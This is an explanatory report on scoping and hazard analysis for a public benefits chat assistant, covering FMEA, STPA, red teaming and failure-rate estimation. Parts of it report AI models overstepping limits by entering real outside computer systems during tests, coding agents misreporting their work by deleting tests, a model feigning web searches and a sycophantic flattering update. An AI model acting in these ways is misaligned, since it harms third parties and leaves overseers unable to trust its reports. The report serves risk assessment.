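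The team can't study actual use before launch, so it has to rely on pilots and similar systems. After launch, someone has to read real conversations, which at the benefits agency contain details of illness, debt and family breakdown. The agency would need to remove names first and limit who reads them. This seems worth doing, because claimants will use the assistant in ways its designers did not plan. Some will paste in letters from other departments and ask what to do. A violent former partner who knows a claimant's password might ask the assistant where she lives now, and its new memory might let it answer.

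She may at least know that the assistant exists, but a system can also harm people who have never used it, as Grok's images harmed the women and children in them. Benefit rules often depend on a household's income, so claimants will tell the assistant about partners, children and lodgers. If one conversation in ten includes such details, the assistant receives information about non-users in 200,000 conversations a month. A mistake about a partner's wages can reduce the whole family's payment. Non-users may also wait longer on the telephone if the agency closes lines.

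Including these people makes the work harder because they have no account, don't fill in satisfaction surveys, and may not know that an AI system played any part in what happened to them. The team has to find them through welfare advisers, complaints and the caseworkers who correct wrong records. But if the team considers only users, it may conclude that the assistant works well just because the people who can use it are pleased with it.

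### Kinds of harm

Organisations tend to assess the harms they already have staff and procedures for. In the Agent Index, the developers of the largest models focus on catastrophic risks, misuse and model behaviour. The companies that sell agents to businesses mostly treat safety as legal compliance and data security. A benefits agency that bought an agent could receive weapons-related test results from the model's developer and a security certificate from the agent's seller, but no information about lost benefit payments.

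The agency should list harms to income, housing, health, privacy, safety at home, equal treatment and the right to appeal, because a wrong decision about benefits can plausibly damage all of them. A shorter list would let specialists examine each harm properly, whereas every addition requires different expertise and produces results that are hard to compare. An accountant can add up missed payments, but nobody can put a convincing figure on the humiliation of a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude picture of her. When the team cannot estimate a harm, it can describe the harm in words and leave the number blank. The official who accepts the residual risk can then see that the team could not estimate the harm, and won't assume from a missing entry that there is none.

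### Harm during testing

Events in 2026 showed that AI agents can hurt outsiders before public release, yet many assessments begin only at release, on the assumption that a system cannot do so earlier. In September Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened in hacking exercises of the kind Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model.

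An outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic partly blames the models, which tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It also believes the incidents would not have occurred if the partner's test environments had been isolated as intended.

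As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. An assessment of the released product, with those safeguards, would have described a safer system than the one that did the damage. The organisations whose systems the models entered were neither customers nor participants in the test, so an assessment that covered only users would have left them out.

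Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. The testing had never included an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Finding out what had happened also took a lot of work. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January, and the company later extended the search to about 481 million. It has since added tests for this behaviour and given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

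Better isolation would not prevent every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given the model access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

Including tests and internal use in the assessment slows engineers down, because someone has to check each test environment before work starts. Leaving them out is reasonable for a system that can only produce text for its own developers. Once a test version can act on something outside the test, the delay is small compared with the damage the check could prevent. The benefits agency needs to know whether engineers test the new functions on invented claims or on the live database. If they use the live database, a routine test could stop a real person's payment weeks before launch.

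### Keeping a wide scope manageable

The obvious objection to a wide scope is that a system's effects have further effects, and a team that follows all of them will either never finish or produce a report too long for anyone to read. Haddon-Cave had good reason to want safety cases to be short.

Examining every possible subject in detail would take too long, but the team can consider each one briefly and decide what to do with it. Suppose a workshop at the agency lists 60 subjects that the assessment might cover, and a full examination takes 40 hours per subject, or 2,400 hours in all. If the team instead spends half an hour on each subject and fully examines only the 12 most severe, it needs 510 hours, about a fifth of the time.

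Ranking by severity makes sense at this stage because the team has not yet run the tests it needs to estimate likelihood. A ranking by likelihood would depend on guesses, and X's "low risk item" shows how reassuring such a rating can be. But if the team looks only at the worst outcome for one person, it will neglect small losses that affect many people. An error that costs 40,000 claimants €5 a month each takes €200,000 a month from people with little money, so the team should also ask how many people a harm could reach.

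The team should record why it left each item out of the assessment and name a person who is responsible for the exclusion and has the authority to reverse it. Someone else should be able to check the reason. "The assistant cannot see bank details" is acceptable because an engineer can confirm it in an afternoon, but "low priority" is not. Companies may resist this because a written exclusion can embarrass them in court if the harm later occurs. Leaving the exclusion unrecorded would protect the company, but it would also deprive other people of the chance to correct a mistake.

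### A scope for the benefits assistant

At launch, the agency's assessment can be fairly small. It should cover the model, the search component, the guidance, and the people who might act on a wrong answer or struggle to reach a human. Once the assistant can remember conversations and change claims, the assessment needs a wider scope. Part of the record might look like this.

| Subject | Decision | Reason | Owner |
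|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated or wrong guidance | Examine in full | People may give up a valid claim | Head of guidance |
| Changes to claims, as far as payment and debt collection | Examine in full | A wrong entry can stop a household's income or create a debt | Head of payments |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Examine in full | Someone else with access to the account could learn an address or an illness | Data protection officer |
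| Partners and children of claimants | Examine in full | Their details affect payments, and they cannot see or correct the chat | Head of casework |
| Closure of telephone lines | Examine in full | Some claimants cannot use a chat window | Head of customer service |
| Test versions | Examine briefly | Engineers use invented claims and have no connection to the live database | Head of engineering |
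| Help with making weapons | Exclude | The model's developer tests for this, and the assistant adds no relevant tools or information | Head of security |
| Conversations in other languages | Exclude | The assistant supports only the national language | Head of customer service |

The last exclusion is based on the assistant's intended use, which may differ from its actual use. If 2% of conversations in the logs are in another language, the assessment leaves out 40,000 conversations a month, many of them probably with people who find the written guidance hardest to follow. The head of customer service would then have to include them in the assessment or stop the assistant from answering in untested languages.

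## Finding the hazards

Once the scope is settled, the agency's team has to list what could go wrong within it. Several methods exist for this, some borrowed from aerospace and car-making. Researchers have tested a few of them, and each time the teams using them missed many hazards, including common ones.

### Hazards depend on the operating setting

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess the hazards of an AI system without first defining where and how it will operate. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers write an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which the vehicle should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm. Similarly, an AI system that gives last year's income limit for a benefit does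 no harm if the user is a history student, but the same answer can cause a widower to lose his benefit.

Khlaaf proposes describing the setting under five headings: the application, the people involved, how data enters and leaves, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the organisation's assets. For the benefits assistant, the agency might write that claimants use it in the national language to ask about current guidance and to change their earnings, address or household. Appeals and changes of bank details would be outside the setting. The agency then has to decide what the assistant should do when a conversation goes outside the setting, and test that it does so. This is harder than in driving, because a car can detect rain, but a chat assistant cannot reliably detect that someone else is typing under the claimant's name.

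General-purpose models are hard to assess this way because the same model may serve a bank, a school and a benefits agency. Khlaaf considers it intractable to assess such a model for every possible use, and notes that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. That leaves much of the work to deployers, who know the setting but usually cannot inspect the model.

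The argument is convincing for hazards like the old income limit, which matter only where somebody relies on the answer, but less so for help with making weapons, since a model that gives usable instructions is dangerous in almost any product. Khlaaf replies that even a risk common to many applications can have different sources and consequences in each. That is true, but a benefits agency cannot run weapons tests, so it makes sense for the developer to test for such hazards once and for deployers to assess the rest.

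### The main methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist or taxonomy | A standard list of harms and a description of the system | The listed harms that could apply |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A diagram of the process, step by step | Ways each step can fail, with scores |
| Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A diagram of who or what controls each process, and the feedback they get | Unsafe actions, their causes and requirements for the design |
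| Red teaming | A working system and people who try to make it do harm | Examples of harmful behaviour |
| Consulting affected people | Time with claimants, their families and their advisers | Harms that staff do not see |
| Replaying past incidents | Reports of accidents and complaints | Hazards that have already hurt someone |

### Checklists and taxonomies

A taxonomy sorts known harms into categories such as discrimination, misinformation and privacy. A team goes through the categories and asks which could apply to its system. This takes little effort and no experience of safety work.

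There is some evidence that using an impact assessment template broadens people's thinking. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, gave each of 38 university students one of three templates, from the Canadian government, the US federal CIO Council or Microsoft. In a single 80-minute class, teams of three or four used their template to assess an imaginary video chatbot. Before the exercise, no student listed effects on people who would never use the product, such as job losses, but several raised them afterwards.

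However, the students also tended to raise whatever their template mentioned. Five students with the Microsoft template listed stereotyping among their main concerns, and nobody with another template did. Several students with the US template worried about children, and only that template had a question about people under 18. The study was small. Because every student had a template, some of the change may have come from an hour of discussion, though that would not explain the differences between templates.

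Half the teams assessed a chatbot for job interviews, and the other half assessed a general-purpose chatbot. With all three templates, students assessing the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of the form did not fit. One student pointed out that each industry could have quite different problems, and Khlaaf makes much the same point.

People can also leave the form blank. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of others. Nearly 53,000 cards still had the template's request for risk details in place of an answer.

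The researchers then compared the risks developers did list with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures.

| Category | Share of risks developers listed | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
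| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | under 1% | 2% |

Developers listed many faults of the model but few things people might do with it, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. When a model card did mention a relevant risk, the description was often too vague to be useful. One text-to-video model's card listed the risk that the model "outputs realistic faces", but not who might use them or for what.

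The size of the gap is uncertain. The incidents come from news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a widower who never claims his benefit. The cards date from July 2024 and describe models, many of which may never have been used in a product. Rao and colleagues also counted the risks published by academic researchers, and 17% of these involved malicious use, which is much closer to the share among incidents. This suggests that developers could have found more of these risks by using a published taxonomy.

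A benchmark, or set of standard test questions, can also become a checklist if a developer looks only for the risks it covers. The EU Code of Practice names four systemic risks of the most capable models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies they test, then matched those capabilities and tendencies to the four risks.

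| Systemic risk | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% |

No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Even the figure for manipulation is too high, because more than nine-tenths of those questions test for factual errors or social bias. Only 642 are about persuasion or deception.

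The low figures don't show that developers ignore these risks, because Prandi and colleagues chose mostly general benchmarks and left out SecureBio's biology tests, which they found both OpenAI and Anthropic use. But an assessor who has only a model's scores on these six benchmarks knows almost nothing about whether the model could help with a weapon, and nothing about whether it could stop a benefit payment.

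### Failure mode and effects analysis

In an FMEA, people from different jobs draw the process as a series of steps and ask how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. In one step of the benefits assistant's process, the search component selects a page of guidance. It could select last year's page or a page about another benefit.

The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for probability and for how hard it is to notice. It multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deals with the highest numbers first. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that this calculation is unsound because the scores are only ranks. A score of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad.

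Suppose the assistant sometimes gives the wrong opening hours, and the team scores this failure 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection, which multiply to 192. A wrongly stopped payment with scores of 8, 3 and 8 also comes to 192, so the team would treat the two as equally urgent. If the team then decides that both are one point more severe, the score for the wrong opening hours rises to 256, but the score for the stopped payment rises only to 216. The agency would then fix the opening hours error first. It can avoid this by not multiplying the scores and starting with the most severe failures.

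Khlaaf's more basic objection is that FMEA suits hardware, where parts break at random and engineers can measure how often. Software errors come from the design and persist until someone changes it. FMEA also looks at one part at a time, so it tends to miss hazards that arise from interactions between working parts. Still, drawing the process is useful because engineers and caseworkers have to explain their work to each other.

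### STPA for a changed claim

STPA is meant for accidents that can happen even when every part works as intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when nobody could drive the rental cars off the ferries in Washington State. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, and the ferries' movement triggered it. An engineer who tested only the device would have found that it worked as intended.

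The method has four steps. First, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the benefits assistant, one loss is that a household goes without money it is entitled to, and another is that it has to repay money it has already spent. The hazard that leads to both is a claim record that does not match the household's circumstances.

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what can act on each process and what feedback they get. The claimant tells the assistant about a change, the assistant writes it into the claims database, and the payment software pays according to the record. A caseworker can correct the entry. The diagram exposes a weakness before anyone has considered how the model might go wrong. The database confirms that it has saved the entry, but nobody checks whether the entry is true. The claimant may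 notice a wrong payment a month later, and the caseworker hears about it only if the claimant complains.

Third, the team takes each action and considers four ways in which it can be unsafe.

| Way of being unsafe | Example for changing a claim |
|---|---|
| The assistant does not act when it should | A claimant reports lower earnings, the record stays the same, and the agency pays her too little |
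| The assistant acts when it should not | A claimant gives up her Saturday shifts, and the assistant records that she has stopped working |
| The assistant acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It records a new job after the monthly payment has gone out, and the claimant gets a debt |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | This does not apply to a single change, but a suspension of payments during a hospital stay could continue after the claimant goes home |

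The team writes down each unsafe action with its context, because the same action may be right in another situation. For example, recording that someone has stopped working is unsafe when she has only reduced her hours.

Fourth, the team looks for causes. Thomas (2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors registered a touchdown, and the software switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The team at the agency can trace the causes of the Saturday error in the same way and choose a safeguard for each.

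| Cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The model interprets "I've stopped working Saturdays" as "I've stopped working" | The assistant shows the new monthly earnings, and the claimant must confirm them before it saves the change |
| The database accepts only "working" or "not working" | The provider adds an entry for changed hours, and caseworkers handle these cases until it is ready |
| The assistant's memory contains an old remark about wanting to quit | The software allows changes based only on the current conversation |
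| Nobody checks the entry before the next payment | The agency sends the claimant the old and new entries by text or letter, and a caseworker approves large changes |

An FMEA could easily miss the problem with the database, because the model and the database both do what their designers specified.

Safeguards need the same scrutiny. If the assistant asks, "You have stopped working, is that right?", the claimant may say yes because she is thinking of Saturdays. She is much more likely to object if the screen shows monthly earnings of €0. The team can therefore set a testable requirement that the assistant must not change anyone's employment status until that person has confirmed the earnings figure the payment software will use.

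Analysts can easily stop looking for causes too early. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for this search, partly because beginners get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and their source is a collection of talks from STPA workshops at MIT. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for the Finnish research centre VTT, reports only that STPA has found faults in some systems that traditional methods missed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) contradicts Leveson and Thomas on cost, describing the method's expense as the main obstacle to its wider use.

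*From Silos to Systems* (2024) found only a handful of earlier applications of STPA to AI systems and provides a guideline for adapting it. The difficulties include opaque models, complex outputs and uncertainty about what a system can do, which is a problem because the third step requires a list of actions. The list is short for the benefits assistant because the provider decides which database commands it can use. If an agent can operate any website, the team can't list every action and would have to restrict the agent or accept gaps in the analysis.

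Language models can now do some of this work, which should reduce the cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to one such tool and found hazards in the tool itself. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system, or the tool could email a report while errors were unresolved. An agency that uses such a tool should have a person check the control structure against the real system, because every later step depends on it.

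### Red teaming

Red teamers try to make a working system do harm. At the benefits agency, one of them could log in with a test claimant's password, as a violent former partner might, and ask for the claimant's address. If the assistant gives it, the transcript shows that the hazard is real and helps the engineers reproduce the problem.

In cybersecurity, a red team also tests whether the organisation notices an attack and responds. Khlaaf objects that AI developers use the term more narrowly, to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and updating it later, which is closer to stress testing. Calling this red teaming may make it sound more rigorous than it is. The agency should test both the assistant and its own response, to learn whether the assistant reveals the address and whether any member of staff would find out.

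A red team's failure to find hazards is weak evidence of safety. How weak depends partly on how many attempts the testers made and partly on what they thought to try. Anthropic, for example, had not anticipated the situation in which its models entered real companies' systems.

### Consulting affected people and replaying past incidents

Claimants know things that staff do not, such as what happens at home when a payment is three days late. A team that works without the people a service affects can overlook a hazard that matters to them. Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two hazard workshops at a London service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin, reported in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014). The workshops included pharmacists, administrators and software developers, but no patients. One group raised the problem that patients may not understand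 their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise, and never returned to it. Earlier safety work at the service had identified patients' understanding as a central issue.

Getting people to take part is difficult. For the FMEA study in English hospitals, the researchers invited 70 health professionals and 14 joined. They later asked the other 56 to comment on the results, and only three had replied after three weeks of reminders. One of the three pointed out important failures that the teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies. Claimants have less reason to answer than hospital staff, so the agency should pay them for their time and also consult welfare advisers, who hear the same problems from many people.

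To replay past incidents, the team takes reports of real failures and asks whether each could happen in its own system. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the model card study, describes a tool that partly automates this. The tool drafts a risk report from 2,672 model cards and 649 recorded incidents. In a preliminary study, 74% of 50 developers preferred its reports to an ordinary model card for assessing a hiring model. This shows that developers find the reports useful, but it does not measure how many hazards the reports miss. Past incidents are also little help in finding the hazards of new abilities, so the agency should add complaints about its caseworkers and older software, since people misreported hours and misread letters long before there was a chat assistant.

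### Estimating how many hazards are still missing

Two teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust carried out separate FMEAs of one process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident, and neither team had thought of them. The numbers are small, but missed doses are a familiar hazard. The teams' probability scores also had little relation to the reports. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Staff do not report every error, so it is unclear whose estimates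 were more accurate.

When two teams work independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one team at the benefits agency finds 24 hazards and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 24, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 20 must be half of the total, which is therefore 40:

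24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together the teams have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different hazards, so about 8 are still missing. The same formula gives about 147 possible failures for the two hospital teams, of which they had found 83.

The calculation assumes that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team, and this is rarely true. Both teams will notice the obvious hazards, and both may overlook the same obscure ones. Suppose neither team could have found another 15 hazards because nobody on either team has ever claimed a benefit. The teams would still find 24 and 20 with 12 in common, and the formula would still give 40. The true total would be 55, and the teams would have missed 23 hazards instead of 8.

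This seems to have happened at the warfarin service. One workshop used a version of FMEA and found 72 hazards in six hours. The other used "what if" questions about each step and found 61 in two hours. Using a slightly refined formula and counting partial matches as half, Potts and colleagues estimated a total of 190, of which the workshops had found about 110. But both workshops used the same diagram, which left out everything beyond the service's direct control. Both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood. The true total is therefore probably above 190.

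The estimate also depends on what counts as the same hazard. The two researchers who matched the warfarin lists agreed only moderately at first. In the agency's example, a stricter reader who accepts only 9 matches would estimate 53 hazards, 18 of them on neither list, while a more generous reader who accepts 15 would estimate 32, with 3 on neither list. The team should agree on the rules for matching before it compares the lists, and report a range of estimates.

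A low estimate of missing hazards is not a reason to stop looking if the two teams are alike. The agency could put engineers and service managers on one team and caseworkers, welfare advisers and former claimants on the other, and have each team draw its own diagram. Their lists would probably overlap less because they would be looking in different places, so the estimate might be too high. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate, and the agency would also have a longer list of actual hazards to work on.

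## Estimating how often a hazard will cause harm in use

After listing the hazards, the agency's team has to estimate how often each one will hurt someone. The hospital teams that studied antibiotics did this by judgement, and their scores had little relation to the incidents staff reported. Testing gives firmer numbers, but any test is tiny compared with the assistant's 2 million conversations a month, and it usually differs from real use in ways that can make the assistant look safer than it is.

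### What a clean test shows

Suppose the team runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no harmful error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the assistant fails in a share p of conversations and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The team can work out the highest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

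The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound. For 3,000 tests without a failure, it is 0.1%, which is equivalent to 2,000 failures a month in 2 million monthly conversations.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate | Chance that the test misses a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
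| 300 | 1% | 20,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 20 | Almost zero |

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would affect 200 people a month, and a test of 3,000 conversations would miss it about three times in four. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. At one minute per test, a caseworker would need 5,000 hours to check them, or about three years of work.

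Common failures are much easier to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented how well it had done, for example by reporting that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one. At that rate, 150 realistic sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

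If the team finds one failure in its 3,000 tests, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, or roughly 3,200 failures a month. After the engineers fix the cause, they need to retest with new questions, because a clean result on the old ones may only show that they fixed those particular cases.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the team writes 100 questions and rewords each 30 times, it has 3,000 conversations but perhaps only 100 independent tests. In the worst case, where every version of a question gets the same result, the bound is 3%, or 60,000 failures a month.

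Some failures may also go unnoticed. In large tests, a second language model, called the grader, usually checks the replies. The team can estimate what share of failures the grader catches by planting 100 known errors. If it catches 80 of them, the team should divide the upper bound by 0.8, so 3,000 tests with no detected failures would be consistent with up to 2,500 failures a month instead of 2,000.

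The team can learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating on the conversations where a failure would do the most damage. Suppose the assistant changes a claim in one conversation in ten, or 200,000 a month. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include only about 300 changes, and finding no errors in them would still be consistent with an error in up to 1% of changes, or 2,000 a month. If all 3,000 tests involve a change and none finds an error, that upper bound falls to 200 a month. The agency would learn nothing new about the other 1.8 million conversations, but a wrong answer there cannot alter anyone's record.

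### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test that records only whether each reply was good or bad doesn't show how likely a harmful reply was. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe reply 999 times and a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a question produces the harmful reply the question's elicitation probability, and proposes using this probability to learn more from tests. Two questions that both passed a test may have very different elicitation probabilities, and the question with the higher one is more likely to get a harmful reply in use.

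They first measure this probability for every question in the test, then study how fast the ten highest values rise towards the top of the ranking. This method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), to make the rise a straight line. For many kinds of data, the highest scores increase by a constant amount each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores, extend it to the number of questions expected in real use, and convert the result back into a probability.

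Suppose the team tests 1,000 questions. The tenth-worst has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst has one in a thousand (10⁻³). The exponent has halved over a tenfold step up the ranking, and the method assumes that it will halve again with each further tenfold step.

| Worst question among | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
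| 10,000 | −1.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 | −0.75 | 18% |

If the team had asked each of its 1,000 questions once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the forecast for 100,000 questions is that one of them will produce the harmful reply nearly one in five times it is asked.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and checked the forecasts against the remaining requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, including samples of only 100 requests, this fell to 72%, and the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts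 were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten.

The agency cares more about whether any of its conversations will go wrong than about the worst question. The method can forecast that too, but with 1,000 test requests its forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Such a forecast is still useful when the alternative is to assume that a test with no failures means a failure rate of zero. A forecast that a payment will almost certainly be wrongly stopped within a month would justify adding a safeguard, even if the forecast is quite imprecise.

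These probabilities are hard to measure in practice. In most of the experiments, the researchers read the probability of one harmful sentence directly from the model's calculations. The agency would need the provider's help to do this, and the result would cover only one of the many ways to word a harmful reply. The agency could instead send each request many times. In a smaller experiment that did this, with 100 to 500 replies per request, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would get a harmful reply more than half the time.

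The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of questions, by a factor of at most about a thousand, and they point out that attackers adapt and users find new uses. Claimants' questions are messier than the 500 the team's own staff wrote, so if the team extends the line from those 500, it will forecast the worst of 2 million tidy questions rather than the worst of those claimants will ask.

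### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make test questions resemble real ones is to take them from real conversations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried this on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The researchers took conversations between users and an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new model then wrote the next reply, and graders counted 20 kinds of failure in these replies, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. After the new model's release, the same graders counted the failures in its real conversations, so the researchers could check their forecasts.

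The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Among the failures whose rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the results, so hindsight is less likely to explain the accuracy.

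However, the replays did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model. They helped mainly where the rate had changed a lot. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and engineers can probably reduce those differences.

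Outsiders can rarely access a company's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. By the 3/n rule, a sample this size has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. The forecasts for ordinary chat were surprisingly good given the data's age. For the six kinds of failure most closely linked to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger.

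The benefits agency could use this method whenever the provider offers a new version of the model. It could replay last month's conversations, have caseworkers check the replies that the grader flags, and compare the result with the version now in use. The method would be much less useful for the change at six months, because the agency's logs would all come from a period when the assistant could only answer questions, and hardly anyone would have asked it to change a claim. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results when a model gains a major new ability. The agency would need people to try the new functions on invented claims, preferably people who have claimed benefits themselves.

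### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a realistic test gives the team no information about a failure that nobody counts. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, and in May published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

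The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and general usefulness. It had also passed the company's safety tests, which at the time focused on misuse and on serious subjects such as suicide and health. The small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it.

Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had measured this, and the update had good scores. OpenAI released the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

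None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made this work part of the release process. One training change also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The trial had a similar weakness, because it too treated users' approval as a sign of quality.

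Afterwards OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a launch even when quantitative results were good. It also planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to the impressions of people who test models by hand. Outsiders cannot check the company's account of the discussion before the launch, but the account is specific about what went wrong and goes against the company's interest.

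The benefits agency could easily repeat the mistake. If it judges the assistant by satisfaction ratings, an answer that wrongly tells someone they qualify will probably score better than one that correctly tells them they don't, at least until the agency asks for the money back. The team should mark every hazard on its list that it has not measured. It has no estimate of how often those hazards will cause harm, even if its results for other hazards are good. When a caseworker says that the assistant seems too eager to agree with claimants, the team should test this before it decides whether to launch, for example with 300 conversations in which the claimant confidently states a wrong rule.

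### Short tests and long conversations

Most tests consist of a single question and answer, or a few messages at most, because short tests are easy to write and grade. In the part of WildChat that Sheahan and Carroll used to compare models from different companies, about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

A test that stops after the first reply can miss failures that appear later in a conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but give an answer that broke its rules after many messages over a long period.

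In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures count people who showed signs of distress and do not show that ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI also cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect, and that the estimates could change considerably with the method.

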